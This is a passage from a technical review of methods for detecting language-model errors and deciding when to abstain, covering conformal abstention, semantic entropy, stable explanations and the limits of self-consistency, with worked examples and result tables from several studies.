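Another version computes $p(C)$ from the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers, rescaled to add up to 1. This rescaling ignores the probability of any answer that wasn't sampled. In an example from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, a model asked where the Sistine Chapel is answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with probability 0.32. If the samples contain only these two answers, they form one group and the entropy is 0, even though other answers have a total probability of 0.2.

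Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any particular answer to it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In the example above, semantic entropy is 0.50 whether the system displays 28 or 6, so someone deciding whether to display 28 needs a score for that answer.

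### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) proposed such a score in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, together with a rule for setting the threshold. The method works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ responses to the question.
2. Show the model the question and two of the responses, and ask it to rate their similarity from 0 to 10. The two match if the rating is above a cut-off. Repeat for the other pairs.
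3. For each response, count how many of the others match it. The response with the highest count becomes the candidate answer, and its count is the *match count*.
4. Give the candidate answer if its match count reaches the threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise, abstain.

The model is given the question in step 2 because whether two responses agree can depend on it. For the request "Tell me a European capital", Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues want to allow "London" and "Paris" to count as a match, since both are correct. An entailment model given only the two names would have no basis for matching them.

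Comparing all pairs is expensive, since eleven responses form 55 of them. The *expected match count* needs only one prompt for each response. The prompt shows that response with all the others and asks how many of them mean the same. Instead of taking the number that the model writes, the program reads the probability $q(i)$ that the model gives to each possible number $i$ and computes the average:

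$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q(i)\, i$$

If the model gives probability 0.6 to "7", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "5", the expected match count is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 7.1. This score can take fractional values, so the threshold can be set more finely, but computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The *greedy version* saves more computation by always using the response at temperature 0 as the answer and comparing the other samples only with that response. Ten extra samples then require ten comparisons, or a single prompt with the expected match count. All the paper's experiments use the greedy version. If a model doesn't allow temperature 0, a developer would have to use an ordinary sample as the answer, both when setting the threshold and when applying it.

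### The threshold rule

To set the threshold, one needs a *calibration set*: $n$ questions with known answers, on which the system has already computed its own answers and scores. For any threshold, one can then count the wrong answers that the system would have given. A question on which it abstains counts as no error. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers let through at threshold $\lambda$, divided by $n$, and let $\alpha$ be the highest error rate that the user will accept. The rule is to choose the lowest $\lambda$ for which

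$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If $W$ wrong answers get through, the left side is simply $(W+1)/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10 per cent, $(W+1)/100$ must be at most 0.1, so the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong answers. Suppose that the greedy match count, out of ten, gives these results:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers let through | $(W+1)/100$ |
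|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 25 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 80 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 74 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 66 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 52 | 5 | 0.06 |

The rule gives a threshold of eight, so the system answers a new question if at least that many of the ten extra samples match its answer.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new question, whose correct answer is unknown. Suppose someone knew that answer and picked the lowest threshold that lets through at most 10 wrong answers among all 100 questions. If the new question is equally likely to be any one of the 100, the chance that it is among those errors is at most 10 per cent. Because the answer is in fact unknown, the actual rule counts the new question as an error. Its threshold is therefore never lower than the one picked by someone who knew the answer, and a higher threshold cannot let more errors through.

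The argument depends on the new question being equally likely to be any of the 100. This holds if the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but trivia questions followed by a patient's question about medication are not, because the medication question always comes last.

The resulting guarantee is

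$$E[R(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the threshold chosen by the rule and $R$ is the probability that the system answers a new question wrongly. It comes from *conformal risk control*, a general method for turning solved cases into a limit on future errors. It makes no assumption about how the model works or whether the score is any good. If the score is poor, the system keeps within the limit by abstaining more often.

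The expectation $E$ averages over calibration sets as well as new questions. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) stress this for the related case of prediction intervals in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*. A company has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the 10 per cent limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test rules designed to keep within the limit for 95 per cent of calibration sets. These rules can make the system abstain much more often. With 99 calibration questions, Hoeffding's bound, a standard choice, adds a safety margin of 12.3 percentage points to the observed error rate. That margin alone exceeds a 10 per cent limit, so the system could never answer. The conformal rule effectively adds 0.9 points.

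### What the experiments found

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on two sets of questions. TriviaQA mostly has short factual answers. Temporal Sequences gives a person's movements during a day and asks when they could have visited a particular place. The model's answers to the Temporal Sequences questions are often long. In one, Gemini says that Jennifer could have gone to the library between 1pm and 4pm, then lists where other people saw her the rest of the day.

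For each question, they took Gemini's answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. They compared the two kinds of match count with *log-probability*, which scores an answer by the probability the model assigned to its exact wording. The table shows results for the conformal rule with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

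| Questions and limit | Score | Wrong answers, % of all questions | Abstentions, % | Wrong answers, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| | Expected match count | 8.2 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| | Log-probability | 8.4 | 21.9 | 10.8 |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5 | 40.5 | 2.5 |
| | Expected match count | 3.5 | 33.1 | 5.2 |
| | Log-probability | 3.8 | 61.4 | 9.8 |
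| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| | Expected match count | 14.2 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| | Log-probability | 14.3 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0 | 100 | – |
| | Expected match count | 7.1 | 65.3 | 20.5 |
| | Log-probability | 6.2 | 54.4 | 13.6 |

Every error rate in the third column is within its limit. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini got about 12 per cent of questions wrong when it answered nearly all of them. At the 5 per cent limit, using the match count to measure agreement cut errors to 2.5 per cent of the answers given, and the system still answered six questions in ten. Log-probability did much worse, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had expected, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token and so depends more on its length than on its truth.

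Agreement worked much less well on TriviaQA. At the 10 per cent limit, the system using the match count abstained on every question, so the rule must have found no usable threshold, even ten matches out of ten. This means that on more than about a tenth of the calibration questions, Gemini's answer was wrong and all ten extra samples appeared to repeat it. Gemini itself judged the matches, so some of them may have been false. The paper acknowledges early on that agreement cannot detect errors that the model makes with complete confidence.

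At the 10 per cent limit, the expected match count seems to have been a poor guide to which questions the system should answer. The system answered about a third of them, and 20.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. Gemini's error rate was also about 20 per cent when it answered almost everything. With a perfect score, the system could have met the limit by abstaining on about 10 per cent of questions, which would have removed half the errors. With the expected match count, it abstained on 65 per cent without improving accuracy. The test set had only 200 questions, so the 20.5 per cent amounts to about 14 wrong answers out of 69, and the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower.

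The guarantee limits wrong answers to 10 per cent of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A user who receives an answer cares about the share of given answers that are wrong, which can be twice that limit. In the example with 99 calibration questions, the chosen threshold lets through 66 answers, of which 9, or 14 per cent, are wrong.

The safety margin matters mainly when calibration sets are small. With ten questions from Temporal Sequences and a limit of 5 per cent, a rule that requires only $L_n(\lambda) \le \alpha$ had an average error of 7.9 per cent using the expected match count. The conformal rule abstained on every question. It must do so with fewer than 19 calibration questions, because even zero errors would give $1/(n+1)$, which is more than 5 per cent. With 3,200 questions, the two rules performed almost identically.

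The results for the stricter rules are hard to trust in small samples. Under the paper's formula for one of these rules, ten calibration questions with no errors still give an upper bound of 34 per cent on the error rate, so with a 10 per cent limit the system should never answer. But in the reported results for Temporal Sequences with the expected match count, it answered 99.6 per cent of questions and was wrong on 12.3 per cent, so the program must have computed something other than the formula.

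### Who marks the answers?

The limit applies to answers that the match function marks wrong, so it depends on the marking. For TriviaQA, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained at least half the words of the correct answer. They checked this rule by hand on 100 responses and found no mistakes.

Marking the long answers in Temporal Sequences was harder. The same word-counting rule made 13 mistakes in 100, and a more common version, which also penalizes extra words, made 45. Gemini therefore rated the similarity between each response and the correct answer, and the conformal rule again set the cut-off. The error to control here is the match function accepting a wrong response as right. Raising the cut-off never adds such errors, just as raising the threshold for answering never adds wrong answers. The chosen cut-off was 7, which left 4 mistakes in 100.

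For Temporal Sequences, the same arithmetic gives $(4+1)/101$, or about 5 per cent, so the true error rate can be expected to exceed the measured one by at most 5 percentage points. For TriviaQA the figure is 1 point. This is a careful treatment of a problem that most studies ignore, but the allowance for Temporal Sequences is large. A measured error of 3.5 per cent is compatible with a true error of 8.5 per cent, well above the 5 per cent limit.

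On Temporal Sequences, Gemini judged both whether the samples matched one another and whether the answer was right. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of difference, such as that between "1pm to 4pm" and "1pm to 5pm", it can count too many matches and also mark a wrong answer as right. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines a similar problem in systems that turn questions into database queries. Running the queries determines both which samples agree and which are correct, so the confidence score and the correctness label are not independent.

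### Could the same rule certify explanations?

The guarantee limits the average rate of wrong answers. It does not establish that any particular answer is true, and it does not cover the reasons given for an answer. Gemini's response about the library includes its reasoning, but the marking prompt is only about how similar two texts are as answers to the question.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that one could in principle compute both the match function and the score from reasoning paths. Since the rule works with any score, a developer could replace the match count with a measure of agreement among chains of thought, such as CoTA. The system would then answer only when its explanations agreed. But the guarantee would still concern wrong answers, because the calibration set labels those.

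A guarantee on faithfulness would need a different label. The loss would be 1 when the system displays an unfaithful explanation and 0 otherwise, and the mathematics would not change. With 99 explanations and a limit of 10 per cent, the system could display at most 9 unfaithful ones. Someone would have to label each of the 99 as faithful or not, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for ordinary questions. An experimenter could build special cases in which the cause of the answer is known, but these would not be exchangeable with the questions that users ask.

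Even with perfect labels, the rule couldn't distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations that had the same agreement score. The model that has memorized the answer to the peaches question, for example, gives explanations that agree completely but are all unfaithful. If such cases made up more than a tenth of the calibration set, no threshold on agreement would be high enough, and the system would abstain on everything, as it did with the match count on TriviaQA.

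### Stable explanations

A method published in the same year gives explanations a more direct role. In *Cycles of Thought* (2024), Becker and Soatto start from the idea that people are confident in an answer when it has good explanations and its rivals have none. For a multiple-choice question, their method takes three steps:

1. Sample $N$ explanations from the model.
2. For each explanation $e_n$, show the model the question as a premise and the explanation as a hypothesis, and ask whether the hypothesis is correct. The probability that the model gives to "true" becomes the weight $\rho_n$.
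3. Put each explanation into a new prompt with the question, and read off the probability that the model gives to each answer.

The confidence in answer $a$ is the weighted average of these probabilities:

$$\hat p(a\mid q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_m \rho_m}\; p(a\mid q, e_n)$$

Suppose the peaches question offers 28 and 6 as choices, and the model writes three explanations. In two of them it adds 11 to 17, and in the third it misreads "fewer" and subtracts.

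| Explanation | Weight $\rho_n$ | Probability of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Jake has 11 fewer, so add | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Solve $s - 11 = 17$ | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Steven has 11 fewer, so subtract | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 2.0, so the confidence in 28 is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05)/2.0 = 0.795. An unweighted average would give 0.63, and simple self-consistency would give 0.67.

The weights are meant to discount explanations that lead firmly to an answer but explain nothing. Becker and Soatto give the example "the answer is always (a)", which would make the model very confident in (a). In a preliminary test, they had GPT-3.5 write explanations for both right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. The probability the model assigned to an explanation's wording barely distinguished the two groups. The entailment judgement distinguished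 them somewhat better, because the explanations for wrong answers had a distinct tail of low scores. Asking the model whether an explanation was "the most likely" one did not separate the groups.

The method treats two explanations as agreeing if they lead to the same answer, without comparing them with each other. The addition and the equation in the table therefore count as full agreement, which seems right. But an explanation that reaches 28 by a false argument would also count as agreeing, unless the entailment judgement detected the mistake.

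### How well do stable explanations predict errors?

Becker and Soatto tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old, using five sets of multiple-choice questions that covered common sense, misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. They sampled five explanations per question at temperature 0.7. The confidence scores apply to the model's default answer at temperature 0, so the sampled explanations do not show how the model reached that answer.

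Their main measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was 0.800, or 0.802 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Self-consistency over chains of thought reached 0.789, the model's token probabilities 0.742, and the confidence that it stated in words 0.610. With GPT-4, the advantage over self-consistency was larger:

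| Questions (100 in each set) | Approximate number wrong | Self-consistency | Stable explanations | Stable explanations, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 16 | 0.734 | 0.875 | 0.849 |
| Misconceptions | 15 | 0.794 | 0.948 | 0.907 |
| Medicine | 18 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| Law | 36 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
| Physics | 8 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Average | | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.852 |

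Becker and Soatto report an improvement on every set, but only if one picks the better of the two prompts for each set. In medicine, law and physics, one prompt did better than self-consistency and the other did worse. The samples are also small. GPT-4 got about eight physics questions wrong, so each of those errors determines about an eighth of the score. The gains are clear only on the common sense and misconceptions sets.

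Most of the improvement over self-consistency seems to come from using answer probabilities instead of counting votes. When Becker and Soatto removed the entailment weights on GPT-3.5, the average AUROC fell only from 0.811 to 0.805. When they kept the weights but went back to counting answers, it fell to 0.767. The 0.811 includes the better prompt's result for law; with the other prompt's result, the average is 0.800, lower than without the weights. The weights helped a little more on another measure, which averages accuracy as the system answers more questions. Judging whether an explanation is sound therefore added much less than measuring how strongly it pushed the model towards an answer.

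Asking a model to check its own output can improve or worsen its decisions about when to abstain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that on science questions from ARC-Challenge, self-checking reduced one Qwen model's error rate from 36.9 to 27.1 per cent when it answered 80 per cent of questions. On TruthfulQA, self-checking made two of the tested models worse at deciding when to abstain. The paper warns that a self-check can give relatively high confidence to wrong answers. The experiment tested checks of answers rather than explanations, but a model that has learned a misconception may also approve an explanation that supports it.

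The order of answer and explanation also mattered. With GPT-3.5, explanations written before the answer gave better scores than those written afterwards on all five sets. In medicine, AUROC was 0.798 with the explanation first and 0.743 with the answer first. An explanation written after the answer is probably a justification of it, and so carries less information about whether the answer is right.

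The scores do not work well as probabilities. *Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy: if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 65 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.15. For GPT-3.5, it was 0.189 with stable explanations (0.176 with the step-by-step prompt) and 0.150 with self-consistency. For GPT-4, all three were about 0.14. Becker and Soatto rightly reply that this measure assumes new questions will resemble old ones, which nobody can check in advance, but a user who sees "80 per cent" will take it as a probability. Poor calibration matters less for abstention, because the conformal rule uses only the order of the scores. One could use stable explanations to rank the answers and a calibration set to choose the threshold.

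### When the questions change

Evidence on how thresholds perform on unfamiliar questions now bears on both methods from 2024. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores on one set of questions, applied them to another, and measured the gap between the intended and actual shares of wrong answers caught.

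When Llama-3-8B was tested on TriviaQA, semantic entropy missed its target by an average of 3.5 percentage points with a threshold from TriviaQA and 7.3 points with one from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same change raised the average miss from 4.1 to 16.9 points for a score based on similarities between samples, and from 3.5 to 25.5 points for the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. Only four of the 19 scores, including semantic entropy, missed by less than 10 points in every test on TriviaQA. The effect was less consistent with GPT-4o-mini, where some scores did slightly better with a threshold from other questions.

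Conformal rules have the same weakness, since such a change breaks the exchangeability they assume. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) moved thresholds between datasets on which the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A rule that adjusted the threshold in response to observed errors failed in the same 14 cases when the change was abrupt, but helped when the questions changed gradually. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which also tunes its thresholds on separate questions, explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for such conditions.

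### Errors among the answers given

Much of the work from 2026 also tries to control the share of given answers that are wrong, which is what users care about. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this share the *selective risk*, and the share of questions answered the *coverage*.

Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise when the threshold does. If a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its selective risk is 20 per cent. If a higher threshold removes 30 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the selective risk becomes 15 out of 65, or 23 per cent. The argument for the conformal rule fails here because it depends on the error never rising as the threshold goes up. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) treats the risk as approximately falling and gives a guarantee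 that holds in the limit of large samples. Kotte starts from the strictest threshold, tests lower ones in turn, and stops at the first that fails, which requires no assumption about how the risk changes.

Kotte also calculates how often a system has to abstain. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and $\alpha$ the limit on selective risk. At best, every abstention removes a wrong answer. Even then, the share of abstentions must be at least

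$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

when $\mu$ is above $\alpha$. For open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average error rate was 44 per cent on TriviaQA and 80 per cent on NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. With a limit of 10 per cent, these models would have to abstain on at least 38 and 78 per cent of questions respectively. Better scores can bring a system closer to this minimum, but only a more accurate model can lower it. The same formula would apply to faithfulness if anyone could measure it. If 40 per cent of a model's explanations were unfaithful, it would have to withhold at least a third of them to meet a 10 per cent limit.

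### Weighted votes over reasoning paths

In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) also apply the conformal method to reasoning paths. They sample several chains of thought and give each a quality score, such as the probability of its wording or a rating from another model. Each chain counts as a vote for its final answer, with a weight based on its score. The confidence is the winning answer's share of the total weight, and a conformal rule sets the threshold. Like Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, they limit wrong answers as a share of all questions.

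On GSM8K, ordinary majority voting was right 82.3 per cent of the time and weighted voting 87.4 per cent. When weighted voting also abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of problems, its accuracy on the rest rose to 90.1 per cent.

Gu and colleagues also work out when abstention can help at all. Let $p$ be the accuracy without abstention, $S_{cor}$ the share of right answers that pass the threshold, and $S_{err}$ the share of wrong answers that do. Accuracy among the answers given is then

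$$\frac{p\,S_{cor}}{p\,S_{cor} + (1-p)\,S_{err}}$$

With $p$ = 0.8, $S_{cor}$ = 0.9 and $S_{err}$ = 0.5, accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.88. If wrong answers pass as often as right ones, accuracy stays at 0.8 however high the threshold, and abstaining only reduces the number of questions answered. This nearly happened with the expected match count on TriviaQA. At the 10 per cent limit, Gemini answered a third of the questions, with about the same error rate as on the whole set.

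The weighted vote resembles the formula for stable explanations, except that each chain votes for one answer instead of dividing its weight among answers by probability. It combines the two ideas from 2024, weighting explanations and calibrating a threshold. An explanation still affects the result only through its quality score and the answer it reaches, so two chains that reach 28 by incompatible arguments increase the system's confidence as much as two equally scored chains that agree at every step.

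## When a model's samples agree, is the answer right?

The idea of trusting repeated answers grew out of a method for making models more accurate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and returned the most common answer. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. In one example, the model had to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature 0, it left out the second stop and answered 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25 miles, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

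Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains of reasoning reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty chains tend to reach different answers. If so, agreement is a sign of correctness. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and they suggested using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty. Conformal abstention relies on the same idea.

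But wrong answers sometimes agree with each other. Suppose a model is right in 40 per cent of its samples. If the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins almost every vote. If they all give the same wrong answer, the right one usually loses, and taking more samples makes it more likely to lose.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Many of the losses must have been small,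 since a model that picks the right option in 10 per cent of samples can lose at most 10 points on that question. Both models are also weak at these questions, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest direct test of agreement as a sign of correctness. In the study, 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Each person compared two conditions on the same questions: the nano model against the larger mini, mini with and without a chain of thought, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. This produced 5,300 entries, each with one person's 50 samples for one question under one condition.

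Ding then measured how closely self-consistency tracked whether the most common answer was right, using a rank correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was never above 0.38 on GPQA but reached 0.59 on AIME, perhaps because GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so wrong samples can easily coincide. The table gives the results for GPQA.

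| Model | Most common answer right, % | Entries with at least 80% agreement, % | Wrong answers among those entries, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Mini | 52 | 59 | 39 |
| Mini with chain of thought | 58 | 59 | 28 |
| Mini, on the questions given to GPT-4.1 | 52 | 62 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 77 | 48 |

GPT-4.1's samples reached 80 per cent agreement on 77 per cent of its entries, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The error rate over all entries was 52 per cent, so keeping only the answers with high agreement lowered it by four percentage points.

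These figures probably make agreement look worse than it would be in careful use. The comparison of mini with GPT-4.1 used custom prompts that didn't ask for a chain of thought. In the other comparison, asking for one reduced the share of wrong answers at high agreement from 39 to 28 per cent. A few GPQA questions also seem to have the wrong answer in the key. Nobody recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with versions dated 14 April 2025. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than mini's, with the same accuracy. These models are now about 20 months old. The 48 per cent describes a model that got half the questions wrong, and should not be applied to models that get most of them right.

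### Are more consistent models more accurate?

In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than mini but not more accurate. A smaller check gave a similar result for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are newer than GPT-4.1 but older than Claude Opus 5.5. At least 8 of Opus's 10 samples agreed on 88 per cent of the 48 GPQA questions, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet, 20 per cent of the answers with that much agreement were wrong. Opus's majority answer was right on 58 per cent of all the questions and Sonnet's on 63 per cent, a difference of about two questions. The check is large enough to show that a larger model's agreement can be misleading, but too small to rank the two models.

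Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a different kind of consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had each model produce something to a specification and then judge whether it had met it. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then choose that option. They compared the models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated physician-confirmed mistakes from a collection of clinical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions.

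This link rests on differences among only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The link also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasons and then judges it. A model that approves almost anything will look consistent on such tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone. It did not measure agreement among repeated samples.

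### From agreement to probability

The more often a model's samples agree on wrong answers, the less their agreement should raise confidence in an answer. Gu and colleagues' formula for accuracy after abstention is a form of Bayes' rule, and it applies here with high agreement as the test an answer must pass.

Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of questions, and its samples reach high agreement on 80 per cent of the questions it gets right and 40 per cent of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, 48 are right with high agreement and 16 are wrong with high agreement, so the probability that a high-agreement answer is right is 48/64, or 0.75. If the samples instead reach high agreement on 70 per cent of the questions the model gets wrong, 28 are wrong with high agreement and the probability falls to 48/76, or about 0.63. It falls only because the samples agree more often on wrong answers,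 since the rate of high agreement on right answers is 80 per cent in both cases.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from financial exams and reports. The models answered each question in its original form and in three variants, which reworded it, reordered the options, translated it or changed it in some other way. Despite the title, they did not judge one another's work. The answer to the original question was right in 91.3 per cent of the 23,170 sets of answers. The next table compares this study and Ding's GPT-4.1 results with the two invented examples. The figures for the two studies are calculated from their published counts and percentages.

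| | Right overall | High agreement when right | High agreement when wrong | Right, given high agreement | Right, given low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Example 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 on GPQA | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.5 on finance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

In all four rows, low agreement changes the probability more than high agreement. This must happen whenever most answers reach high agreement, because the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs, must equal the starting probability. If a model's samples nearly always agree, high agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right, and the rare cases of low agreement are more informative.

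In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers with high consistency were wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the others. They stress that 60 per cent of all errors had high consistency, but so did 90 per cent of all answers.

They also argue that the problem hardly depends on the threshold, since the number of consistent errors barely changes between thresholds of 0.6 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, this follows from their formula. If one of four answers differs, the consistency score drops to 0.59, and no score between 0.59 and 1 is possible. They also highlight that 77.7 per cent of the consistent errors were identical across all variants. That is 942 errors, exactly the number of consistent errors on multiple-choice questions, where any score above their threshold of 0.8 requires identical answers.

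### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as one that appears in every sample. The answer at temperature 0 must be wrong, and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 must all mean the same thing. An entailment model decides whether two answers match.

One study tested ways of detecting errors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy distinguished ordinary errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, where the samples all give the same wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost from the definition, because semantic entropy is lowest when all the samples match, while some right answers vary a little between samples and so look less certain.

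Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So a larger share of their errors were ones that agreement cannot detect.

Reasoning before the answer may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Both modes used the same trained model, so differences in training could not explain the results. Althoubi took eight samples per question and measured the share of pairs of wrong samples that gave the same answer. With thinking on, this share rose for the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. It rose in all ten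 combinations of two model sizes and five question sets. When Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes produced at least two wrong samples, it still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

The models also made fewer mistakes with thinking on. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. Wrong answers became rarer but more uniform, and these effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much as it did with thinking off. Agreement was still good for ranking answers, but slightly less so with thinking on. Its AUROC fell from 0.95–0.96 to 0.92–0.94 on MATH-500, and from 0.87–0.89 to 0.81–0.83 on the other four sets.

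Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to samples with higher confidence scores. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was reliably better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority 98.5 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues had reported a gain of five points from weighted voting on GSM8K, so the benefit may depend heavily on the model and the source of the weights.

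Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors explain why agreement predicted correctness so poorly in Bahuguna's experiment. When Qwen's samples agreed most, its majority answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 per cent of the time, less often than when its samples agreed least. But Bahuguna's models had no thinking mode, so this can't be the whole explanation, and Bahuguna doesn't settle on a cause.

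On multiple-choice questions, some agreement comes from the order of the options. Ding had models answer 48 GPQA questions repeatedly with the options shuffled. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every shuffle on only 56 per cent of questions, and mini's on 35 per cent. Both chose option D about 15 per cent of the time, when 25 per cent would be expected if position had no effect. If the options are in the same order for every sample, a preference for a position pushes all the samples toward the same answer, and the agreement looks like confidence. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into disagreement.

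### How many samples is ten samples?

Repeated errors limit what extra samples can reveal about the truth. Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $v$ be the variance of one score. If the scores of two samples for the same question have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent samples would give $v/n$. The correlated samples are therefore worth only as many independent ones as

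$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $n = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred samples would raise it to 1.98, and no larger sample could raise it above $1/r = 2$.

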